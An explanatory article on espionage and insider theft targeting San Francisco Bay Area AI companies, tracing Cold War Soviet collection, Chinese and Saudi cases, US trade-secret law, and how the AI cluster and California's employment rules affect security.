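# Espionage and insider spying against AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area

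## What AI companies hold and who might steal it

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an engineer at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI is unusually close to its main competitors. Anthropic is also headquartered in San Francisco, and Google is in Mountain View, roughly an hour's drive south. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and what they know is worth a great deal to foreign governments and to one another. Some thieves try to break in over the internet, while others work at the company or know someone who does. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the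 risk that someone with legitimate access takes or leaks secrets, deliberately or through carelessness.

### Four things worth stealing

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in files on guarded servers. The company produces them by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but it is a lot to move across a network unnoticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists size as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model's normal output is a predictable kind of data, text. The attacker's advantage is that customers send the model an enormous number of requests every day, so attackers can hide stolen data among the replies.

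A thief who gets the file can run the model, or adapt it to a new purpose, without further research, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. The thief still needs software that fits the model's design and enough suitable chips. The file may also reveal some of the methods used to build the model, but it does not contain instructions for building the next one.

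Source code and infrastructure designs are also valuable to thieves. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working as one machine, and a company may spend years learning how to build and run it. The best public description of such material comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, the more than 1,000 files he was accused of stealing covered the workings of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate and carry out tasks, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. To use the files, a thief would still need a data centre, engineers good enough to adapt the designs, and, for the chips, a factory willing to make them. The files could save a well-funded company with those resources years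 of trial and error, but they would be of little use to anyone else.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as non-public techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. An insight may improve training, for example through better data cleaning, improve a model after its main training, or let the finished model run on fewer chips. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit into a few sentences that a researcher can memorize and take out of the building. The same insight often exists in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who found it, so securing one copy does little to protect the others.

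These ideas matter because they substitute for hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by nearly a factor of three each year. On that trend, a company whose methods are a year behind needs about three times the computing power to match its rival. An insight can also be reused across many models. A thief who stole the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers before its inventors published it would have gained no working model, but could have improved every model trained afterwards.

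That benefit depends on being able to train models, which takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. The cost is easy to underestimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which RAND cites for its efficient methods and not for any theft, reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one well-known model, but outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief without such resources could still sell the stolen idea to someone who has them. Insights also lose their value, some within weeks, because other researchers find the same thing independently or something better replaces it.

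Business and government plans, which are found in slides, messages and conversations, take the least technical skill to use. By the Justice Department's account, meetings in the OpenAI conference room often covered product plans, business opportunities, commercial relationships and the company's dealings with government, as well as unpublished research. The useful part may be as short as a launch date, a price or the name of an agency about to sign a contract. The thief needs only to hear it early and know someone who can act on it. A competitor could change a bid, and a foreign ministry could learn what Washington is about to buy or how far ahead a company believes it is.

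### Who would want them

State intelligence services are the most capable attackers. They can combine hacking with recruiting insiders, wait years for a result, and survive failures that would ruin a business. RAND ranks attackers in five grades, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of leading states. Intelligence services may also want things of no commercial value, including evidence of what a model can do for an army.

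State-linked firms are harder to classify, because a government may own a company outright, fund it, or merely have legal power over it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, US government guidance for technology start-ups, warns that China's National Intelligence Law allows intelligence agencies to compel organisations and individuals to help them, with no right of refusal. A Chinese firm that took American code only for its own use might therefore have to hand it over later. The law is a reason for concern about where secrets end up, but it is not evidence that an official ordered or knew of a particular theft.

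Rival companies have ordinary commercial motives, and the clearest examples come from older technology businesses. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the taking of thousands of confidential files from Comet, a technology manufacturer. The court wrote that, with those files, the takers delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP Power's new product lines in nine days. Although the court ordered a new trial over a jury instruction, the nine-day turnaround gives some idea of how much time a competitor can save when it already has the staff and money to use what it receives.

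Employees who want to start their own business may also steal trade secrets. Donald Olgado worked at Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, and downloaded several thousand files containing trade secrets to an external drive. Prosecutors argued that he meant to copy one of its products for an unauthorised spin-off. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Donald Olgado* records that a jury found him guilty on all eleven counts of possessing stolen trade secrets, a verdict he challenged on appeal. Such founders may have no foreign connection, or they may look for investors abroad. If they do, one person can be an employee, a competitor and a supplier to a foreign firm in the same year.

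### Five kinds of insider

Each of these takers can use an insider, but insiders come to it by different roads. The examples that follow are invented.

A recruited employee already has a legitimate job when an outsider approaches them. For example, an intelligence officer posing as a consultant might learn that an engineer is in debt and offer him $50,000 for a training script.

An outsider recruits a placed applicant before the AI company hires her. For example, a foreign company pays for a graduate's studies, tells her which laboratory to apply to, and expects a monthly report once she is hired.

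Some insiders are self-starters, who take files before they have anyone to give them to. For example, an engineer might copy chip designs to a private account in March and start writing to investors in September.

Some insiders who take company material are leaving for another job and regard the work as partly their own. For example, a researcher might save three years of experiment notes on his last evening and open them on a competitor's laptop on Monday.

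A researcher who tells a friendly stranger at a party why the latest training run went so well may never realise that they have leaked anything.

Nobody has established how common each type is at AI companies. The nearest figures are older and broader. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) drew on roughly 1,100 cases of deliberate wrongdoing by insiders and found that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them, or 14 per cent. Taken at face value, this means most malicious insiders start on their own initiative. The figure probably understates recruitment in espionage cases, since competent intelligence services hide their involvement, and it excludes people who reveal secrets through careless talk. Even so, a company that watches only for foreign recruiters will miss many of the insiders who act on their own.

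A computer log records a large download to a private account the same way whether the employee is being paid by an outsider, planning a business or moving to a new job. Investigators have to look for the purpose in messages, travel and finances. Sometimes there is no download to find. In a case against several Silicon Valley engineers, the Justice Department alleges that defendants photographed screens to avoid detection, and that Google files ended up on work devices at other companies.

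Employees who leave raise a further difficulty, because they are entitled to change jobs and to be good at the next one. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions, the personal skills, talents or abilities an employee develops at work are not trade secrets. A folder of code is plainly not a personal skill, while a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running probably is. Many algorithmic insights fall between the two, and a court would have to decide whether the person took a specific secret method or just experience.

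### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

The main criminal law in this area is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It protects trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that leaves its designs open to everyone may therefore weaken its case. The Act defines two crimes with confusingly similar names, both in Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

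Section 1832 covers trade-secret theft, the general offence. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied, sent or otherwise took the secret without permission, or received it knowing it was stolen. The defendant must also have intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and have intended or known that the owner would be harmed. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, as an AI company's secrets usually do. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and, according to the Justice Department, a fine of up to $250,000 on each count. An organisation faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater.

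Economic espionage, under section 1831, covers the same ways of taking a secret, but the prosecution must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. It does not have to prove harm to the owner, and the benefit need not be economic. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, refers to "any manner of benefit", so a military advantage would count. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, ten times the maximum fine before Congress raised it in 2013. An organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

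Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies. In those cases the information need not have been a real trade secret if the defendant reasonably believed it was. Someone who only talks carelessly normally commits neither crime, because each requires a person to act knowingly and with a particular purpose or knowledge.

The hard part of an espionage charge is proving the link to a foreign government. A defendant's foreign passport or a foreign buyer is not enough. If the beneficiary is a company, the prosecution must show that a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, and that the defendant intended or knew of the benefit. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he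 would benefit China's government, but left in place the theft counts, which involved the same secrets, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Prosecutors can also use other statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* mentions computer fraud, wire fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The charge against the OpenAI engineer, under a law on intercepting speech, does not require proof that a trade secret or a foreign government was involved.

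Some in Congress want to make the foreign element easier to prove. In July 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced a bill to treat every company based in a designated foreign-adversary country as an instrumentality of its government. "In China, everything is an instrument controlled by the state," he said, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026). The bill would free prosecutors from having to prove state control company by company. It would also classify some thefts as economic espionage even if no official was involved.

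## Spying in the Bay Area before the AI boom

Foreign governments were spying on Bay Area technology companies decades before the AI boom. The best-known account is "How Silicon Valley Became a Den of Spies", by the journalist Zach Dorfman, published in Politico in July 2018. Dorfman relied largely on unnamed former US intelligence officials, so outsiders cannot check much of what they told him. He repeated the main findings in Carnegie Council's *China's Spies in California with Zach Dorfman* (2018). Government reports and court records support the broad outline of the Cold War spying, but the officials' word is often the only evidence for later Russian and Chinese activity.

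### Soviet collectors and their shopping list

San Francisco was the first place outside Washington where the Soviet Union got permission to open a consulate. Dorfman's sources said intelligence officers there were already collecting intelligence on technology companies in the 1970s, along with military bases, defence contractors and California politicians such as Ronald Reagan.

Gertz (1985), in *Silicon Valley fends off 'cloak and data'*, reported an FBI agent's estimate that a third of the 45 to 50 diplomats were spies, while Time gave the FBI's figure as about half of at least 41 officials. The diplomats could travel only 25 miles from San Francisco, which put most of Silicon Valley off limits, but students from Warsaw Pact countries at Stanford and other local universities did not have this restriction. Soviet trade and science delegations also came to California about four times a month,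 and the same FBI agent thought that roughly a third of their members were spies. Recruiters preferred to meet Americans in countries such as Mexico, Canada and Austria because they felt safer there.

In October 1986 the United States expelled 13 officials from the Soviet consulate. Counterintelligence officers told the Los Angeles Times (*Bay Area Departures May Benefit FBI*) that the loss would hurt the Soviets, but that they would probably rebuild, perhaps with agents who had no diplomatic cover and were harder to follow. The FBI had never had enough people to follow the agents it knew about.

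*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), the fullest public description of what the Soviets wanted, describes an ordering system run by the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development. Designers in 12 industries asked for particular Western machines or documents. The commission compiled their requests into a list, set aside money for the items, and divided the work among the KGB, Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), the East European services and several civilian agencies. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 orders a year, and the collectors filled about a third. One order was for a Fairchild machine that tested memory chips. The Soviets obtained it and copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work. They also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept part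 of its product number to avoid confusing their own engineers.

A second programme bought factory equipment in bulk through front companies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment that reached the Soviet Union this way, and more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that helped. It said the equipment had cut the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years down to four to six.

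These figures are worldwide, and they come from a government that was arguing for tighter export controls. Even so, they show that much of the collecting was not espionage in the usual sense, since about 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified. Trade officials, visiting scientists and academic bodies supplied much of the total, but Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners helped acquire about 90 per cent of the items Moscow judged most significant.

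The Office of the Secretary of Defense also expected copying to become harder. To reproduce a newer chip, engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and then master the factory's processing steps, which the chip itself did not contain.

CIA director William Casey wrote in *Technology for Peace* (1984) that the Soviets singled out small, innovative computer and chip firms, partly because these firms' security was usually too weak to stop a determined intelligence service. He told a Silicon Valley audience the same year that their firms were the primary target of Soviet and East European intelligence, according to BloombergQuint's *Russian Hijacking of U.S. Tech Didn’t Start With Facebook* (2018).

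The espionage case that most alarmed local executives involved Systems Control, a small defence contractor in Mountain View. James Harper, a Silicon Valley engineer, got documents on American missiles and missile defence through the woman he married, who was secretary to the company's president. He sold them to Polish intelligence, which passed them to Moscow. Harper testified that he received $250,000 for thousands of pages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), although Gertz put the price at $560,000. Harper pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and received a life sentence. Dorfman later read Harper's declassified Polish file and found that he had kept selling the Poles embargoed technology long after he began selling missile secrets, as Dorfman wrote in The Brush Pass.

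Not all the buyers were communist. The Japanese companies Hitachi and Mitsubishi each paid a $10,000 fine in an industrial espionage case, according to *Spying, deception synonymous with Silicon Valley*, a 1984 press report. FBI officials told Gertz that agents from China, Taiwan, Japan, France, Israel and Korea were also active in the valley, though the officials thought the consequences for national security were far smaller. More than 30 years later, Dorfman heard a similar list of friendly countries that included France, South Korea and Israel.

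### The Russian consulate until 2017

Russia inherited the consulate, and Dorfman's sources believed that it used the building to intercept communications in Silicon Valley. According to Longreads (2017), which summarises Dorfman's Foreign Policy article, they also described men in suits standing on a beach with handheld devices. Some former officials suspected that the Russians were mapping the points where America's fibre-optic cables meet, but no public evidence establishes what the men were doing.

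On 31 August 2017 the Trump administration ordered Russia to close its San Francisco consulate within about two days. Black smoke rose from the chimney the next day. Russia said the smoke was part of its efforts to "preserve the building", according to The Moscow Times, but some commentators thought the staff were burning papers. The closure is weak evidence of technology theft because, as KQED (2017) reported, the administration ordered it in retaliation for Russia's expulsion of American diplomats.

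### Chinese collection through business, universities and families

The former officials Dorfman cited said that China relied less than the Soviet Union had on trained officers in a consulate, and more on businesspeople, students, travellers and employees of the companies themselves. An employee might sell a piece of technology to a state-owned Chinese company. Others were asked only to click on a link in a phishing email sent to the whole company, which let hackers in and allowed the employee to claim it was an honest mistake. Dorfman told PBS News Hour that Chinese agents had also used threats to coerce people with family in China, warning, for example, that relatives could lose their home.

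The same officials said that China also watched the Chinese community in the Bay Area because Beijing worries about dissent abroad. They said that China's Ministry of State Security recruited a member of Senator Dianne Feinstein's San Francisco staff in the late 2000s. He was her liaison to that community and had no access to classified information, but he would have been useful to a foreign intelligence service for knowing the people in the community and what they were saying. The FBI told Feinstein about him, and she dismissed him.

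Chinese companies could also buy technology legally. They invested in American start-ups and searched bankruptcy courts for failing firms with useful products, according to WHYY's *China makes a big play in Silicon Valley*. Such purchases might still worry U.S. officials.

The court record only partly matches this picture. Many of the cases involved employees, and many involved Chinese money, but none of the Bay Area convictions described below depended on proof that China had coerced the defendant.

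### Early economic espionage cases

The first people convicted of economic espionage were two Silicon Valley engineers, Fei Ye and Ming Zhong. Federal agents arrested them at San Francisco airport in November 2001 as they tried to board a flight to China with stolen chip designs in their luggage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Plead Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from Silicon Valley Companies* (2006), the secrets came from Sun Microsystems and Transmeta, and the men planned to use them in a microprocessor that their company, Supervision, would sell. The city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang were to fund Supervision and receive a share of any profits. The two men had also applied to the 863 Program, China's national fund for high technology.

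Prosecutors brought ten counts, and in December 2006 each man pleaded guilty to two counts of economic espionage. Each received a year in prison. Prosecutors never alleged that the Chinese government knew about the theft, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese engineers jailed for spying*. Because the men pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether a promise to share profits with a city and a province was enough to make the theft economic espionage. In 2009, a jury heard a similar case against two other engineers, Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge. It acquitted them on some counts and deadlocked on the rest, and prosecutors never won a conviction.

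Xiaodong Meng's case had a clearer link to a foreign military. Meng left Quantum3D, a San Jose company that made simulators for military training, and joined a competitor. He then used a Quantum3D program called Mantis in a sales demonstration for the Chinese navy's research centre in Beijing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage* (2008). He also exported fighter-pilot training software without a licence. Meng pleaded guilty to one count of economic espionage and one count of violating arms export law, and was sentenced to 24 months in prison and a $10,000 fine. Even so, prosecutors thought he was after profit and felt no particular loyalty to China, so they asked for a lighter sentence, according to 6abc's *Engineers sentenced to 1 year for espionage case*.

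Walter Liew's case, by contrast, began with a Chinese state-owned buyer that wanted a specific technology. Liew ran a small engineering company in Oakland. The American chemical company DuPont had a better process than its Chinese competitors for making titanium dioxide, the pigment that whitens paint and paper, and would not license it to them. Liew hired former DuPont engineers who knew the process and sold the information to companies in the state-owned Pangang Group, which was building its own plant. Dorfman told PBS News Hour that the purchase saved the buyer hundreds of millions of dollars in research. In March 2014 a San Francisco jury convicted Liew of economic espionage, trade-secret theft and other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 15 years. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the espionage and trade-secret convictions, but it overturned his convictions for witness and evidence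 tampering and sent the case back for resentencing.

Universities, like state companies, could benefit from stolen secrets. In 2020 a San Jose judge found Hao Zhang guilty of stealing trade secrets between 2010 and 2015 from Avago and another American maker of wireless components. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy* describes the beneficiary, Tianjin University, as an instrumentality of the Chinese government. The university had backed a company to make the components. Zhang and his main partner had met as students in California and then taken jobs at the two American firms.

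Ordinary theft between American rivals went on throughout this period and usually brought shorter sentences. A federal judge sentenced Suibin Zhang to three months in prison for stealing trade secrets from the chip company Marvell, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Silicon Valley Engineer Will See Prison After Conviction* (2013).

### The Apple car engineers

By 2018, valuable secrets included self-driving car technology, which depends on machine learning as well as sensors and custom chips. Apple restricted information about its car project to about 5,000 employees, and about 2,700 of them could use the project's databases.

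In April 2018, Apple employee Xiaolang Zhang returned from paternity leave and a trip to China and told his supervisor that he was resigning to work for XPeng, a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor found him evasive and alerted Apple's security staff. They saw that his network activity had jumped in the days before, and found video of him leaving the building with a box late on a Saturday night. He had taken circuit boards and a server, and had copied files to his wife's laptop. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July as he was leaving for China. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison. Prosecutors did not accuse XPeng of wrongdoing.

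Prosecutors charged a second engineer on the project, Jizhong Chen, six months after Zhang's arrest and two months after the Justice Department launched its China Initiative against theft on China's behalf. A colleague had seen Chen taking photographs in a restricted work area. Investigators said that they found more than 2,000 Apple files on his personal devices and that he had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor. Chen pleaded not guilty and was still awaiting trial in 2023.

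Both men faced the general charge of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors did not allege that either had acted for the Chinese government.

### Operation Aurora

An intelligence service that can hack into a company from abroad does not need an employee to steal for it. In January 2010 Google announced that it had discovered an attack from China the previous month, and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. The attack also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Researchers at the security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, after a word they found in the attackers' software.

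According to The New York Times, the attack began when a Google employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message and landed on a malicious website. The site took control of the employee's computer through a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft did not yet know about. The intruders then moved through Google's network to software developers' computers at its headquarters, and then to a store of source code. They copied code for the system that controlled passwords for Google's services.

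Google said the attackers also wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had got into two accounts but had seen only limited information, such as subject lines.

With this route, nobody has to live in California or carry evidence onto a plane, and American police cannot easily arrest the spies. But an outsider must find the right files in an unfamiliar network and may not understand them, while an employee often knows which files matter and why. Dorfman's example of the employee who merely clicks a link combines the two methods, since the insider lets the hackers in while doing almost nothing.

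### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia obtained private information about its critics through two employees of Twitter, which was then based in San Francisco. Neither employee took any technology.

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, as a media partnerships manager in 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Abouammo v. United States*. He helped prominent users in the Middle East, which gave him good reason to know Saudi officials. In December 2014 he met Bader al-Asaker, a senior aide to Mohammed bin Salman, the future crown prince. Al-Asaker gave him a watch worth at least $20,000. Abouammo then looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption and had more than a million followers. Over the following months al-Asaker paid him $300,000, much of it through a Lebanese bank account in a relative's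 name.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter running. Prosecutors say that he met al-Asaker in Washington in May 2015 and within a week was looking up users on a large scale. By November he had allegedly opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 that the Saudi police had asked Twitter about. His job gave him the technical ability to see this data, but he did not need it for his work. The data could include telephone numbers and internet addresses, which can help a government identify and locate an anonymous critic.

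Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Prosecutors charged both men in 2019, but Alzabarah has never stood trial, so the claims about him remain allegations.

At Abouammo's trial, his lawyers argued that the watch and the money were thanks for doing his normal job well. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five others. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2024 but told the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

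On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for giving FBI agents a false invoice to explain one of the payments (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The agents, who were from San Francisco, had visited him at home in Seattle in 2018. The justices held that prosecutors should have brought the charge in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and not in California, where the investigators worked. The ruling concerned only where that charge belonged, so his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent stands.

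### What companies had learned by 2021

In the 1980s Ford Aerospace, a defence contractor with 5,700 employees in Sunnyvale and Palo Alto, taught its staff how Soviet recruiters worked, and in four years they reported six attempts to recruit them. In one case, a stranger who spoke flawless English joined an engineer who was dining alone on a trip abroad and struck up a conversation. The engineer suspected a recruitment attempt and told the company's security manager. The manager told Gertz that the man had posed as a salesman but turned out to be a suspected Soviet spy.

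An employee who reported a suspicious approach also protected Tesla in 2020. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, spent several days socialising with a worker from its Nevada factory, took him to Lake Tahoe and then offered him money to install malicious software. Fortune (2020) reported that Kriuchkov's partners would flood the company's website with traffic as a distraction while the software copied data. The employee went to the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov. The gang seems to have wanted a ransom, but a foreign government could have made the same approach.

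Companies had also become better at checking departing employees. Apple reviewed Zhang's network use and the building's camera footage as soon as his resignation seemed odd, and within days it had a good account of what he had taken. After Aurora, Google rebuilt its internal network so that every request, even from inside the network, had to come from a known person on a known device.

Neither measure does much against an employee who uses his own account and laptop and has not resigned. Alzabarah looked up accounts for about six months before Twitter confronted him. In July 2020, almost five years later, too many people could still reach Twitter's internal tools. A group led by a Florida teenager telephoned employees, tricked some into giving up their passwords, and used the tools to take over the accounts of Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others.

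Dorfman told PBS News Hour that some companies also did not report thefts because they feared for their share price or were embarrassed that their security had failed. The prosecutions before 2021 therefore include only thefts that a company or the FBI noticed and somebody was willing to pursue, and there is no good way to estimate how many others there were.

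## Why a cluster of AI firms helps spies

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors were putting more than half of the world's AI funding into the Bay Area. AI companies worldwide raised $65 billion in 2023, $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, according to a report by the data company Crunchbase and the conference organiser HumanX, summarised in *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026). The Bay Area received 60 per cent of the 2025 total, or about $126 billion, in only 22 per cent of the deals, so most of that money went to a small number of very large companies.

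The Real Deal's *Bay Area captures 52% of global AI funding* (2025) reported that the region received nearly $70 billion of the $134.6 billion in AI funding worldwide in 2024. That worldwide total is higher than Crunchbase's for the same year, so different counting methods may explain some of the apparent rise from 52 to 60 per cent. The region's lead is still clear, since Bay Area start-ups of all kinds raised $154 billion in 2025, compared with $118 billion for the next ten start-up regions combined, according to Walker's *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone* (2026).

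The leading companies are just as concentrated, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all headquartered between San Francisco and Mountain View. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, by the investor Gil, lists six generative AI companies among the ten most valuable private start-ups in the Bay Area, whereas seven of New York's top ten were in finance or cryptocurrency.

Office space gives a rough idea of how many people work at these companies. The Real Deal reported that AI companies were growing to occupy about 5 million square feet. At 150 to 200 square feet per worker, that would hold 25,000 to 33,000 people, not counting the much larger campuses of Google and Meta.

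Much of the AI industry is outside the Bay Area. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is based in London, Microsoft and Amazon are near Seattle, and the strongest Chinese companies are in cities such as Hangzhou and Beijing. Most data centres are also far from San Francisco, because they need land and a great deal of electricity. Northern Virginia has the largest group of them in the United States, OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its main training site in Memphis, Tennessee. A model's weights may therefore never be stored in California, but the Bay Area has the people, including engineers with permission to open the files and researchers who know how to build the next model.

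### What a spy gains from the cluster

An intelligence officer working abroad needs a believable job, a home and a circle of acquaintances, which can take years to build. In San Francisco, that effort gives the officer access to many targets, rather than the single one available in a town with one important company. If an engineer at one company refuses to help, the officer can approach someone at a competitor without moving or changing his story. He can also check one source's information against another's. Even a diplomat under the 25-mile travel limit applied to Soviet diplomats in the 1980s could visit the headquarters of both OpenAI and Anthropic today.

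There is no public count of the foreign intelligence officers now targeting AI in the region. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," the security consultant Randy Watt said in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in October 2026. Watt's firm sells threat assessments, and he gave no evidence for the number.

Employees of rival companies also live in the same neighbourhoods, go to the same parties and send their children to the same schools, so a stranger has plenty of chances to meet them seemingly by accident. OpenAI's security training includes a story, possibly fictional, about a spy who brings a child to a San Francisco playground and asks an employee there about work. The company also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen protectors on public transport, according to Mint. Someone listening in a café near an AI company's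 office is much more likely to hear something useful than someone in a random café in a city where few people work in AI.

Competing AI companies may rent floors from the same landlord and give keys to the same cleaning contractor. A spy who recruited one of the contractor's workers could get into several companies, none of which had hired that person or could see the contractor's other contracts. OpenAI asks staff to wipe their whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning workers are compromised, though nobody has publicly shown that any were.

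Suppliers learn even more, because they need designs and delivery dates to do their work. Apple and OpenAI, which are suing each other, share some manufacturers. According to Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, OpenAI alleges that Apple pressed suppliers to reveal what they were doing for OpenAI, which of their workers had experience with Apple, and where those workers were assigned. OpenAI also says one supplier moved its OpenAI work to the night shift to keep it from overlapping with Apple's. Apple denies trying to suppress competition. Whichever company is right, a supplier that works for both knows things about each that the other would like to know, and a spy inside the supplier would know them too.

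Start-ups and investors make probing questions seem normal. A founder selling software to AI companies has to ask what slows their researchers down. An investor deciding whether to back a former Anthropic engineer will ask what she can do that others can't. Recruiters ask candidates what they have worked on. A foreign intelligence officer who takes one of these jobs, or pretends to have one, can ask the same questions without arousing suspicion.

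Small companies may be poorly prepared for insider threats. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said that some of the smaller companies he had advised on them "just haven't thought about it at all", according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He thought the problem was worse at companies whose investors wanted a product quickly. Carlin was describing his own clients and audiences in 2024, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

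### People who leave with what they know

The cluster also makes it easy to change jobs. A researcher who leaves one San Francisco company for another can keep the same apartment and friends, and she takes some of what she knows to her new employer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 people at a company know a valuable training technique, and 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year. Six will have left after one year, about 11 after two years, and about 22, more than half of the original group, after five.

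The company will probably replace the people who leave and teach the replacements the technique. If it keeps the group at 40, 52 people will have learned the technique by the end of the second year, and 12 of them will work somewhere else. If each of those 12 independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling a new employer, the chance that at least one does is about 46 per cent, so the company could lose the secret even if most of its former employees keep it.

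If competitors would discover the technique themselves within six months, only about three of the original 40 will have left before it loses its value. Fast job changes therefore do the most harm when an idea stays useful for years. The example leaves out where people go. Someone who retires or becomes a teacher is much less of a risk than someone who joins a competitor, and in the Bay Area a competitor is usually hiring nearby.

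### California employment law

In many places an employer can have employees sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some months or years after leaving. California voids nearly all of these agreements. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes a contract void to the extent that it stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs, so DeepMind's London staff can face restrictions that would be void in California.

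California courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. Under that doctrine, a court may stop a former employee from taking a new job if his old company persuades it that the jobs are so similar that he is bound to use the company's secrets, even if he means to keep them. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), a California appeals court refused to adopt the doctrine because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses the case and a 2010 decision that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation under California law.

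A company can make employees sign confidentiality agreements and sue those who take documents, but it cannot treat a move to a competitor as wrongdoing in itself. This freedom to change employers helped Silicon Valley grow, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). It also helps someone who wants secrets, because a job offer is a lawful and unremarkable way to approach the people who have them.

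### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI's dispute with Xuechen Li, one of its engineers, shows how much a company can do under these rules when it thinks a departing employee has taken files. Li accepted a job at OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued him in federal court in San Francisco on 28 August. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer fraud law, and fraud. The company alleges that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and later admitted taking its secrets. Li denies wrongdoing.

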